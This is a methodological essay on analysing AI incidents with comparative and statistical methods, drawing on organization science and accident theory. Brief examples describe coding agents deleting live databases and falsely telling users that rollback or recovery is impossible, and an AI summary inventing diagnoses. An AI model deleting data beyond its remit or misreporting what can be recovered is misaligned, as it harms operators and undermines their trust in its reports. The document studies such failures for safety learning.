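The most obvious change is the number of incidents that can be coded. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote a codebook, used it as a prompt, and had Claude Opus 5.5 code all 9,001 of their incidents. The model had to support every label with a quotation and an explanation, which makes the labels much faster to check. Its agreement with a human coder on 100 incidents was .92. The labels covered the kind of harm, who suffered it and which organizations were involved, all of which articles usually mention. The agreement figure doesn't measure how well a model would identify causes that the articles leave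 out.

Agreement between people is often no better than agreement between people and models. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to incidents, two human annotators had an overlap of .66 with each other, while the model's overlap with them was .76 and .81. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models with three human coders on texts from 14 political science studies. Except for one old model, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and they disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. On the seven more reliable tasks, the models matched a human coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed with each other, and 66% when they didn't.

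Comparing the answers of several models therefore takes little effort and helps find ambiguous incidents. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people first code a small random sample and revise the codebook, then review the cases on which several models disagree. The random sample is still necessary because models can all give the same wrong answer. For example, if an article attributes an incident to "human error" and omits the fact that the software had no approval step, every model may miss that cause.

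*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models vote on 6,639 incidents. It warns that its measurements are weaker for 342 AIAAIC cases, which read like news summaries, than for security incidents. Most public incident collections consist largely of such summaries, so researchers should check agreement separately for each kind of source.

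Language models code incidents cheaply, so researchers can also try different models and prompts until one gives the answer they want. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured this risk with 18 models, 37 annotation tasks and 2,361 hypothesis tests. Some combination of model and prompt could produce a false positive in 94.4% of cases where there was no real effect, and some combination could hide the effect in 98.1% of cases where there was one. Newer models probably disagree less, but a researcher who sees the results before choosing a configuration can still pick a convenient one. The remedy is to choose the model and prompt before looking at the results, keep every raw response, and report whether a second model changes the conclusion.

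### Mill's methods

Once the table is complete, the simplest way to look for causes is with two methods John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. The method of agreement looks for the one condition shared by cases with the same outcome. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of four students who get sick after lunch. One had pizza and a cookie and another had a hot dog, but all four ate coleslaw, so the coleslaw is the suspected cause. The method of difference compares a case that has the outcome with a similar one that doesn't, like the two coding agents that differed only in whether they had a permission check.

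Both methods are good for finding possible causes. Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, objected to using them to prove causes from a few cases, because that requires assuming that a cause always produces its effect, that the data contain no errors, that the outcome has only one cause, and that causes don't interact. These assumptions rarely hold for social processes, and they are no more likely to hold for AI failures.

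Suppose four students fall ill after eating bad coleslaw, which sickens only half of those who eat it. A healthy student who also ate some will seem to rule out the coleslaw as the cause. So will a fifth sick student who skipped the coleslaw but has flu, because the five have no food in common. Coding errors can also wrongly rule out a cause. Suppose a condition was present in all 12 failures and coders are right 90% of the time. The chance that they record it in all 12 is .9¹², or 28%, so the method of agreement would usually reject it.

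Comparing incidents can also mislead when a harm requires two failures together, because each comparison may reveal only one of them. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded every failure mode that applied to each of 499 incidents. When false AI-generated information reached a court, they concluded that two failures were necessary for the harm: the system had made something up, and the user had not checked it. If we compare such a case with one in which a lawyer caught the false citation, the missing check looks like the cause. The fabrication looks like the cause if we instead choose a case in which an equally careless lawyer happened to receive correct citations.

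One response is to give up certainty and compare probabilities, as Sekhon recommends in *Quality Meets Quantity*. A researcher would then ask how much more often failure occurs with the condition than without it. Another is to keep describing conditions as necessary or sufficient, but look for combinations of them. Mahoney and Goertz associate this approach with qualitative researchers, who often assume that several paths can lead to the same outcome.

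### Looking for combinations of conditions

Ragin's qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is the best-known method of this kind. It gives each condition, or combination of conditions, two scores. The sufficiency score, usually called consistency, is the share of cases with the condition that had the outcome. The necessity score, usually called coverage when researchers assess a sufficient condition, is the share of cases with the outcome that had the condition. Both scores also work for conditions that are matters of degree, such as an instruction rated 0.7 for vagueness, but yes-or-no conditions are easier to follow.

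The table below uses invented data on 12 sessions in which a coding agent deleted live data and 12 comparable sessions in which it didn't.

| Condition | Present in failures | Necessity | Sufficiency, failures only | Present in non-failures | Sufficiency, all 24 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nobody was watching the session | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 11 of 12 | 12/23 = .52 |
| B: the operator had given the agent live credentials | 9 of 12 | .75 | 1.00 | 3 of 12 | 9/12 = .75 |
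| C: the instruction was vague | 5 of 12 | .42 | 1.00 | 5 of 12 | 5/10 = .50 |

When only the failures are included, every condition has a sufficiency score of 1, because every included case failed. Even a condition that prevents most failures would score 1. Only the necessity scores vary, and they make A look most important.

Including the successful sessions changes this ranking. Half of the 24 sessions failed, so a condition that scores near .50 barely helps predict failure. A scores .52. It passes the test for a necessary condition, but only trivially, because nearly all the successful sessions had it too. These data can't show whether watching would help, since only one session had someone watching. Only B clearly distinguishes the two groups, and even its result is uncertain. If B were unrelated to failure, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 4%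 of the time.

Because this is a case-control sample, the score of .75 depends on how many non-failures were included and is not a failure rate. With 120 non-failures in the same proportions, it would fall to 9/39, or .23. Anyone who uses QCA on such a sample should compare the sufficiency scores with the sample's share of failures instead of applying a standard cutoff.

C looks useless by itself, since it was equally common in both groups. QCA also checks whether C matters in combination with other conditions, using a "truth table" with a row for each possible combination. We can leave A out of the table because it hardly varies.

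| Live credentials (B) | Vague instruction (C) | Sessions | Failures | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Yes | No | 8 | 5 | .63 |
| No | Yes | 6 | 1 | .17 |
| No | No | 6 | 2 | .33 |

All four sessions with both live credentials and a vague instruction failed, while vague instructions without live credentials were mostly harmless, a pattern that a comparison of averages would have missed. On this reading, a vague instruction is an INUS condition, the philosopher J. L. Mackie's term for an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A vague instruction doesn't cause a deletion alone but completes one of several combinations that do.

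The analyst next chooses a cutoff for which rows count as sufficient, and the same 24 sessions support different theories depending on that choice. Schoon and colleagues note that analysts often use .8 or .9. With either cutoff, only the first row qualifies, and the conclusion is that deletions follow from live credentials combined with a vague instruction. With a cutoff of .6, the first two rows both qualify. Since they differ only in C, the method drops C as irrelevant, a step called Boolean minimization, and the conclusion becomes that live credentials are enough.

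Small samples make the choice harder. Nine of the 12 sessions with live credentials failed, including all four vague ones. If vagueness made no difference, there would still be a one-in-four chance of all four failing. One more vague session that ended well would lower the first row's score from 1.00 to .80, the lower of the two usual cutoffs. The number of rows also doubles with each condition. Ten conditions give 1,024 rows, and 24 incidents would leave at least 1,000 empty. QCA is therefore most useful with a few well-defined conditions chosen beforehand. A published analysis should show the full truth table and the results at other cutoffs.

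### Returning to the cases that don't fit

The exceptions show the researcher which incidents to reread. Three of the 12 failures happened without B, and three sessions with B ended well.

Rereading the three failures might show that the agent in each found live credentials in a file, as the PocketOS agent found an access token. The researcher could then redefine B as "the agent could obtain live credentials", which would cover all 12 failures, but must also recode the 12 non-failures under the new definition. If agents could have obtained credentials in ten of the non-failures, the new condition has a sufficiency score of 12/22, or .55, and distinguishes failures from non-failures much less well than the old one did. If the number stays at three, the score is 12/15, or .80, and the new definition is better.

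In the three successes with live credentials, the database may have rejected a wrong command, which would suggest a new condition to code in every case. Or the agent may never have issued one, in which case the theory should claim only that credentials make deletion more likely. An analyst can't tell which is true without reading the files on these cases, whatever cutoff they use.

The researcher should keep the original table and regard the revised theory as a hypothesis until it has faced other incidents.

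### Conditions that rule a failure out

QCA can also be used to find the conditions under which a failure does not occur. Schoon and colleagues used it this way to study infighting within governments, because cases of a rare outcome may have little in common, while the many cases without it show more regular patterns. Four conditions or combinations of conditions met their 10% threshold and together covered 57% of the country-years without infighting.

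| Where no infighting occurred | Share of country-years without infighting | Chance of seeing none there if outbreaks were random |
|---|---|---|
| The country had no imperial past | 10% | 23% |
| The population was above 27 million | 17% | 7% |
| Some groups were excluded from power, few ethnic groups shared it, and linguistic diversity was low | 37% | 0.2% |
| No groups were excluded, income was high, and linguistic diversity was low | 10% | 23% |

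The chances in the last column are this high because the data contain only 14 outbreaks. In the second row, for example, the chance is about .83¹⁴, or 7%. Only the third result would be surprising by itself, and even that one came from a large search. Seven yes-or-no conditions, taken alone or in combination, give 2,186 possibilities, so some of them would probably have been free of infighting by luck.

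Schoon and colleagues calculated a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling their data. The interval describes only how much of the data the four conditions cover. It doesn't test whether infighting is impossible under those conditions, because the original data contain no outbreaks there and so no resample could contain one. The cutoffs also matter. Schoon and colleagues point out that moving the threshold for a large population from 26 to 27 million would reclassify a country of 26.8 million.

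A company with complete session logs could use this approach to find settings under which its agents have never deleted live data. A public incident collection can't be used this way because it lacks the sessions in which nothing happened. Even complete logs may contain too few sessions. If 14 of 5,155 sessions ended in a deletion, the overall rate would be 0.27%. A setting with no deletions in 515 sessions could still have a true rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence, which is about twice the overall rate. The company would need about 1,100 sessions without a deletion to show that the setting is safer than average, and more if it had picked that setting from a long list.

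## How organization science learns from rare events

A search through session logs needs thousands of sessions and more than a handful of failures. An organization often has to decide what to change after only one serious accident. Researchers in organization science, who study how companies and public agencies behave, have worked on this problem for decades, mostly in aviation, spaceflight and hospitals.

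### Getting more out of one event

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways an organization can learn from a rare event. The organization can experience the event more richly, or it can simulate events that did not happen.

Experiencing an event richly means examining more of its details, considering several interpretations, and using it to reconsider what the organization wants. In one British case, an AI-written summary gave a man false diagnoses, and a distracted reviewer saved the uncorrected version. An investigator who looked only at the reviewer's distraction would recommend more careful reviewers. A richer account would also cover how the screen displayed the two versions, how many summaries the reviewer had to check that day, and why the software accepted a summary that named a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". The health service,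 which already wanted accurate summaries, might now also want patients to be able to find mistakes, since this one came to light only because a nurse questioned it.

The second strategy uses two kinds of imagined event. One kind is the near-history, an event that almost happened. If the reviewer had saved the corrected version, the incident would not have happened, and if the man had not booked a blood test, the false record might still be in use. Because each alternative differs from the real event by one small step, the service has probably had many errors that reviewers caught, and it may have some false records that nobody has found.

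Hypothetical histories depart further from the facts, often by combining estimates of separate steps. Suppose the tool writes 100,000 summaries a year, 2% contain a serious error, and reviewers let 1% of those errors through. That makes 20 false records a year. The service could make this estimate even though it knows of only one false record. But the estimate depends on the accuracy of each rate. If most errors occur in long records, where tired reviewers miss 10% of them, the figure is closer to 200.

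March and his colleagues also note that organizations have to balance agreeing on what an event means against interpreting it correctly. In *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, Rerup and Zbaracki (2021) call learning reliable if the resulting understanding is public, stable and shared, and valid if people can use it to understand, predict and control what happens. Reliability in this sense is unrelated to agreement between coders. The health service's explanation, "one-off human error", could easily become a reliable lesson because it is simple and requires little of anyone, but it is valid only if such errors hardly ever recur.

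At the invented rate of 20 false records per 100,000, an audit of 1,000 saved summaries would find none about 82% of the time. The service would need to audit about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An audit of 1,000 summaries before review would find about 20 errors. The service would therefore learn much more from the same effort by checking an earlier step in the chain, where failures are more common.

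### Rare events as statistics and as stories

Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira's *Experiencing the Improbable* (2009) distinguishes two views of rare events. On one view, a rare event is a probability estimate, usually calculated from how often the event has occurred. On the other, it is an opportunity to make sense of something unique, and what people learn depends on which features they treat as important.

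The first view is of little use after a single event. If a company has had one deletion in 10,000 agent sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The company could reasonably carry on as before if the true rate is near the low end, but should probably stop if it is near the high end. The second view is more useful because the records of that one deletion may show that an access token had rights nobody knew about, which the company can remove without knowing the true rate.

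The second view is risky because an event's most memorable features may not be its most important. March and colleagues note that an event can become critical because of its place in history, its effect on what people believe, or its power as a metaphor. A deletion after which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" makes a better story than one caused by an outdated configuration file, but it is no more useful for predicting the next deletion.

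### Why the wrong lesson can win

William Starbuck is pessimistic about learning from rare events. In *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* (2009), he observes that people see many peculiarities and outside influences in a rare event, so they can easily conclude that it has no lesson for the organization as a whole. Uncertainty also leads to wishful thinking, biased probability estimates and playing to audiences. Some reactions are more sensible, such as looking for more data or acting cautiously.

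Starbuck considers prior beliefs the most important influence, since people who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn. Prior beliefs can have this effect even on someone who weighs evidence correctly. Suppose an investigation produces evidence that is ten times as likely if an agent's permissions were at fault as if they were not. A manager who started at even odds should now be about 91% confident that the permissions were at fault, but a manager who started at 1% should be only about 9% confident and may see no reason to change anything. Asking people for their beliefs before the investigation therefore helps everyone see whether they disagree about the evidence or about what they assumed beforehand.

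Organizations also discard evidence because it looks like noise. *Noise as Signal in Learning from Rare Events* (Maslach, Branzei and colleagues, 2018) treats noise as potentially informative. Suppose a company that makes a coding agent receives thousands of confused complaints, most of them about users' own mistakes. About one a month says the agent wrongly claimed a rollback was impossible, but after an update, five arrive in one week. Each is easy to dismiss, but five or more in a week would happen by chance only about once in 150,000 weeks. If the company tracks 50 equally rare kinds of complaint, chance alone would produce such a cluster in about 2% of years, which is rare enough to justify reading the five complaints closely.

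Even a well-supported lesson may not prevail, because people have different interests. Rerup and Zbaracki traced what four actors learned after the ferry *Estonia* sank in 1994. Politics shaped how the actors traded validity against reliability. Sometimes the new knowledge was both valid and widely shared, but more often it was only partly so. Rerup and Zbaracki do not consider this a defect, because different actors took different aspects of the disaster into account. They conclude that conflict is essential to effective learning.

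That conclusion seems right for AI incidents, but only if the parties have similar access to the evidence. PocketOS's founder blamed both the agent and the cloud provider's interface for the deletion of the company's data. A model developer might look only at the agent and a cloud provider only at the interface, so a dispute between them could bring out more of the facts than either would alone. If one company holds all the logs, however, its version may become the shared lesson because nobody else can check it. Researchers should record who proposed each explanation, what they stood to gain from it, and which explanations later accounts left out.

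### Do failures teach more than successes?

These ideas come mostly from close study of a few organizations. Other researchers have used large data sets to measure whether organizations improve after failures.

*Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, studied organizations that launch rockets into orbit. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they reviewed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression to estimate how an organization's record affected the chance that a later launch would fail. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail afterward, but there was little significant learning from success. They also estimated that after a year, organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If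 those rates stayed constant, about 70% of the learning from failures and 4% of the learning from successes would remain after three years.

However, part of this pattern could be an artifact of the method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* examines the standard model in this literature, which predicts an organization's next outcome from its cumulative numbers of successes and failures. The paper lists Madsen and Desai's study as an example of this approach. It applies the model to random data in which 1,000 attempts each had a 1% chance of failing, regardless of earlier outcomes. In one such data set, each past failure seemed to reduce the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, more than the entire risk. Across 1,000 simulated data sets, most results were statistically significant by the usual test.

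A small example shows why. Suppose an organization makes ten launches, and the fifth and tenth fail.

| Launches | Earlier failures | Earlier successes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 to 3 | Success |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | Failure |
| 6 to 9 | 1 | 4 to 7 | Success |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | Failure |

One launch in five failed up to and including the first failure, and again after it, so the organization did not improve. But among launches with the same number of earlier failures, the one that failed always had the most earlier successes, because each stretch ends with a failure. This makes successes look dangerous in the model. When a linear version is fitted to these ten launches, each success raises the estimated risk of failure by 20 percentage points. The risk did not actually rise over time, so the first failure gets an estimated effect of minus 80 points, which offsets those increases.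 Failures that occur at random produce the same false pattern on average. Running totals also drift over time in a way that invalidates the usual significance tests.

The paper then applied the standard model to 41,704 American liver transplants at 99 centers and to random outcomes for the same operations. The apparent learning was about twice as strong in the random data as in the real data. The paper also used a better test, with 111,619 operations, to check whether a patient's death within a day of surgery made the next patient at that center safer. The next patient's risk was instead about 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of about 1.1%. A temporary problem at the center may have affected both patients. This test would also miss slow improvement, for example if a center took a year to redesign its procedures.

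The critics did not reanalyze the launch data, and they say that the controls in earlier studies may have reduced the problem. Still, the size of Madsen and Desai's effect is hard to rely on much. The launch data also have a version of the survivor problem that Denrell described, because organizations that give up after a failure make no further launches, and those that continue may have been better to begin with.

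### Airline accidents with varied causes

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied which kinds of failure airlines learn from most. They collected all 1,346 accidents and serious incidents that US investigators had recorded for 310 commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. Two coders read the reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories. After training on 50 reports, agreement between them reached a kappa of .87.

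They measured how varied an airline's causes were with an entropy index,

H = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with a single cause scores 0. One with two mechanical causes and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical, a pilot and a maintenance error scores 1.10. They calculated the index both within each event and across all of an airline's events in the previous three years, giving recent years more weight.

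| Variety of past causes | Standard deviation | Change in later events per 100,000 departures for a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Within each event | 0.23 | −0.88 |
| Across events | 1.99 | −1.66 |

The average was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures, so these are large differences. Haunschild and Sullivan think varied causes push an airline to look beyond the most obvious explanation, often pilot error. One airline executive told them about two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline noticed that its emphasis on leaving on time had encouraged both the pilot and the mechanics to hurry. If both accidents had involved de-icing, the airline might only have added a new de-icing rule.

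Airlines whose accidents had more varied causes also had fewer pilot errors later, which fits this explanation. The result would fit equally well if the pilots themselves had learned more from varied accidents, and Haunschild and Sullivan say they cannot separate the two explanations. Variety across events helped specialist airlines, which fly few types of plane, more than others, and it had no visible effect among the major carriers. Repetition helped only when accidents had a single cause.

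The critique of the standard model also names this study, but it applies less directly here. Haunschild and Sullivan's main result concerns the variety of causes, with the number of past events as a control, and they used a three-year window, which is close to what the critics recommend. My main reservation is that variety across events and the number of past events are hard to separate, because their correlation was .82. An airline that has had an unusually bad three years will tend to score high on both, and will probably do better the next year even if it has learned nothing.

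Both studies relied on data that public AI incident collections lack.

| What the researchers had | Launches and airlines | Public AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A list of attempts | Every launch, including successes; departures for each airline | Usually no count of sessions or deployments |
| Failures that are hard to hide | Launch failures and plane crashes | Many failures that never leave the company |
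| Stable categories | A start date of 1983, because accident reporting changed that year | Tags and rules that editors still revise |
| Official investigations | Government reports with narratives and often coded causes | Mostly news reports |

A list of accidents without the number of departures would have made the safest group of airlines look the most dangerous. The 12 largest airlines had 531 of the 1,346 events, far more per airline than any other group, but only 1.18 per 100,000 departures. The 174 medium regional airlines had 8.78. Even aviation data had gaps, since airlines reported minor incidents less consistently than accidents, and a new government surveillance system greatly increased the number of reported incidents from 1984.

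### Near misses

Since serious failures are rare, safety researchers also study near misses, which are events that almost became failures. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* explains that near misses are common enough for statistical analysis that would be unreliable with accidents alone. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new safeguard has halved a deletion rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, it would need about 470,000 sessions before the safeguard and as many after it. If near misses are ten times as common and also fall by half, about 47,000 sessions in each period would be enough.

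The second assumption may be wrong. A prompt that asks for confirmation before each deletion could turn failures into near misses, so the number of near misses would rise while the company became safer. It is therefore important to record what prevented the harm. Definitions of a near miss differ on whether chance must have helped. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* defines it as any incident that does not reach the patient, which includes errors that a routine check caught. A deletion command that a permission check blocks would count under a definition like the second but not under the first.

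People often draw the wrong conclusion from near misses. In 2002, a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that the foam damaged a rocket booster but didn't affect the mission, and that there was little follow-up. In January 2003, foam broke off during the launch of Columbia, and the damage led to the loss of the shuttle and its seven crew. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. The researcher, Desai, attributes the difference in response to NASA having regarded the Atlantis flight as a success.

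Dillon and Tinsley tested this tendency experimentally. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss felt less danger and so chose a riskier option than people who did not know about one.

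The same event can seem to support opposite conclusions. Suppose a company thinks its coding agent is equally likely to be risky, issuing a dangerous command in 10% of sessions, or safe, issuing one in 1%. In either case, half of dangerous commands cause harm. In the next session, the agent issues a dangerous command that happens to cause no harm.

| How the company records the session | Chance of this if the agent is risky | Chance if it is safe | Resulting probability that it is risky |
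|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous command, no harm" | 5% | 0.5% | 91% |
| "No harm" | 95% | 99.5% | 49% |

A company that records only the outcome of a near miss treats strong evidence of danger as slight evidence of safety. A near miss can still be evidence of safety in another way. If the company knows how often the agent issues dangerous commands but not how often those commands cause harm, each harmless one is a reason to lower its estimate of how often they do. March and colleagues made a similar point about pilots, for whom every avoided collision is evidence both that the danger is real and that they can avoid it.

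In earlier research cited by *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* (Kutsch, Siala and colleagues, 2025), people were more likely to take corrective action when they thought of a near miss as something that "almost happened". An incident record could therefore say, if this is true, that an agent "came within one click of deleting the customer database" instead of saying "no data lost".

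Hindsight bias creates the opposite error, because after a serious accident almost any earlier near miss looks like an ignored warning. Before treating a near miss as a warning, a researcher should check whether similar systems that never had an accident had just as many near misses.

### What carries over to AI incidents

Describing a single event in detail works well for AI incidents too, because it needs no denominator. A researcher can collect several accounts of a database deletion, describe how it could most easily have ended differently, and list what each party learned. It is also worth trying to choose varied incidents. If a false medical summary and a deleted database both got past a reviewer who had too much to check, that overload is a better candidate for a general cause than anything found in two similar deletions. The airline results support choosing varied incidents only indirectly,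 since they concern what airlines learned from their own accidents, not what outsiders can learn from a collection of other people's.

AI companies can simulate incidents more easily than airlines can. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* reports that flight crews must take part in simulations after a significant safety event. One exercise, based on a Canadian crash caused by ice and snow on the wings, changed crews' attitudes and helped them recognize the effects of fatigue and stress. An AI company could have its engineers respond to a simulated deletion in which the agent falsely reports that recovery is impossible. This would test how people respond, which replays of the model leave out.

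Near-miss reporting can work inside companies that log what their agents do, but it works much less well in public collections, which rarely receive near misses. According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), aviation and nuclear power have long looked for accident precursors, while hospitals and blood banks started later. Aviation companies also pool their data, and Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) names programs in the United States and Europe and one run by the airlines' international association. AI companies could pool near-miss data too, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a session, a dangerous command and a near miss. More reports are not always better. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* warns that many submissions only remind operators of hazards they already understand but find hard to avoid, and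 that the money spent on reporting might do more good if it went to safety improvements.

Learning curves do not carry over to public collections, because a fall in a company's recorded incidents could mean that it learned, that fewer people used its product, or that journalists lost interest. Estimates of how long lessons last are also hard to transfer, since an airline may fly the same type of plane for decades, while an AI company may replace its model within months. A lesson about permissions should still apply to the new model, which can't delete a database it lacks permission to delete. But the company would have to retest any lesson about which instructions the old model tended to misread, because the new model may not misread the same ones.

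## Testing a theory on cases it was not built from

A researcher who builds a theory from a set of incidents has to test it on other incidents. The researcher chose the theory because it fits the original ones, so it would fit them even if it were false.

Suppose a researcher reads six incidents and notes 50 features of each, such as the day of the week and the programming language. Each feature is present in half of all cases and is unrelated to failure and to the other features. The chance that all six incidents share a given feature is 1 in 64, but the chance that they share at least one of the 50 is about 55%. The researcher is more likely than not to find a feature that looks like a cause. Six new incidents would usually expose the mistake, because the chance that all of them have that feature is only 1 in 64.

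### Setting up a fair test

The coding-agent deletions suggested that operators recover their data when someone keeps a copy that the agent cannot delete. To test this, a researcher should first write down a dated prediction and define its terms. The definition of "copy" must not depend on whether the recovery worked. Otherwise, the researcher could explain away any failed recovery by saying that the copy was not a real one.

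The researcher should also say in advance which result would count against the theory. Suppose the theory implies that operators with such a copy recover their data 90% of the time, while a rival view implies that operators recover it half the time with or without a copy. In ten new cases with a copy, the chance of eight or more recoveries is about 93% if the theory is right and about 5% if the rival view is right. Seven or fewer recoveries would therefore count against the theory, but a single permanent loss would not.

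The new cases can be later incidents, or incidents that the researcher set aside before starting.

| What to hold back | What the test can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | Patterns due to chance | Errors common to both halves, such as those from relying on the same news outlets |
| Everything after a certain date | Theories that fit only older products | Theories that fit only one kind of product |
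| A whole domain, such as medical tools | Theories that apply only where they began | Theories that will stop working when products change |

Duplicate reports need merging before the split, since two reports of one incident could otherwise end up on both sides. Incidents that the researcher already knows well, such as the Replit deletion, belong with the cases used to build the theory. If the researcher changes the theory to fit the held-back incidents, the new version has to be tested on new ones.

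Uneven reporting distorts the held-back incidents in the same way as the incidents used to build the theory, so testing on them does not correct for it. Comparison cases that did not fail are also still needed.

### Accident theories and the cases behind them

Accident researchers have argued for decades over theories that came from one-sided sets of cases. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, he explains that some systems have complex interactions, in which parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily understand. Some are also tightly coupled, so that steps follow quickly in a fixed order and a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent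 teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple.

In a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling, small failures will eventually combine and defeat the safeguards. Perrow calls this a system accident, and he considers it "normal" because it is built into the system, not because it is frequent. The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. Better management may not help much, because tight coupling requires central control while complex interactions require decisions by the people on the spot.

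High-reliability theory, by contrast, came from organizations with long records of safety. According to Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the theory's founders studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid managers and firefighting teams, among others. They concluded that an organization can avoid system accidents if it puts safety first, learns from small problems, and has backups for both equipment and people. Leaders set the goals centrally, but even the lowest-ranked sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds constant training and using simulation to imagine failures.

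The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) retells the story. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, and when engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, managers overruled them. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. It can happen without anyone intending harm, since the people who approved the launch believed it was safe.

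| Theory | Outcome in the original cases | Cases that could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Accidents | Complex, tightly coupled systems that stay safe |
| High reliability | Good safety records | Organizations with the same practices and poor records |
| Normalization of deviance | A disaster after many safe flights | Organizations that accepted similar deviations without a disaster |

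Normal accident theory started from accidents, and high-reliability theory started from organizations that had largely avoided them. Perrow saw the problem with studying only one outcome in the way accidents are investigated. If investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, but nobody looks at the plants that had both conditions and no accident.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 provided a second test of Vaughan's theory. A NASA history volume (2006) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the organizational causes lay in the shuttle program's "history and culture". This supports Vaughan, but it tests the theory only on a later accident in the same organization. Vaughan's book had also been out for seven years, so investigators could have known what to look for.

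### Sagan's test with nuclear weapons

In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test normal accident theory against high-reliability theory by using formerly classified archives to examine accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. The case was a good choice because both theories have clear implications for it. Perrow's chart of industries places nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems. High-reliability theorists could expect to find a well-run organization, because the arsenal had backups, strict discipline and a record without an accidental detonation.

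| Question | What high-reliability theory implies | What Sagan found |
|---|---|---|
| Do backups make the system safer? | Yes | They may do more harm than good |
| Does the organization learn from close calls? | Yes | Often not, partly because of politics and cover-ups |
| Does safety come first? | Yes | It lost out to group interests, production pressures and "macho" values |

Sagan concluded that high-reliability theory did worse than normal accident theory, but he also changed normal accident theory. According to Perrow, Sagan gave much more weight to group interests and the limits of human reasoning, which added another reason why accidents are inevitable. These additions came partly from the nuclear cases, so they need to be tested on other cases.

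Leveson and colleagues object that the near misses can support either side, because they can be read as evidence of how close the country came to disaster or of how well the defenses held. The absence of an accidental detonation does not show which reading is right, since 60 years without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of nearly 5% a year.

A stricter version of Sagan's test would record what kept each near miss from becoming an accident. A safeguard that worked as designed would support high-reliability theory, and pure luck would support Perrow. Improvisation is harder to classify, because high-reliability theorists count skilled front-line staff as part of the system, while a critic could call the same act luck. Both sides would have to agree on how to code the cases before reading the files.

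### Can either theory be wrong?

Perrow claims that accidents are inevitable but gives no time limit, so no accident-free period can contradict the claim. High-reliability theory is also hard to refute. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) points out that when an accident happens, the theory's supporters can say the organization had stopped acting like a high-reliability one.

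Loose definitions add to the problem. Karlene Roberts, one of the founders of high-reliability research, counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that almost any organization would meet this definition. If a catastrophe were possible every second, an organization that failed once in every 20,000 opportunities would have about four catastrophes a day.

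Perrow admitted that his rough idea of how often an industry had accidents might have influenced his judgment of how complex and tightly coupled it was. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he wrote that "the scheme would have to be tested by examining systems not included here". Leveson and colleagues think the scheme fails even on the industries it includes, because commercial flying is very safe while mining and oil refining, which rank lower on Perrow's chart, are dangerous. This is a little unfair to Perrow, who expects mines to have many accidents from single failed components. A better test would have engineers score each system's design without knowing its accident record, and then count only system accidents, leaving out those caused by a single failed component.

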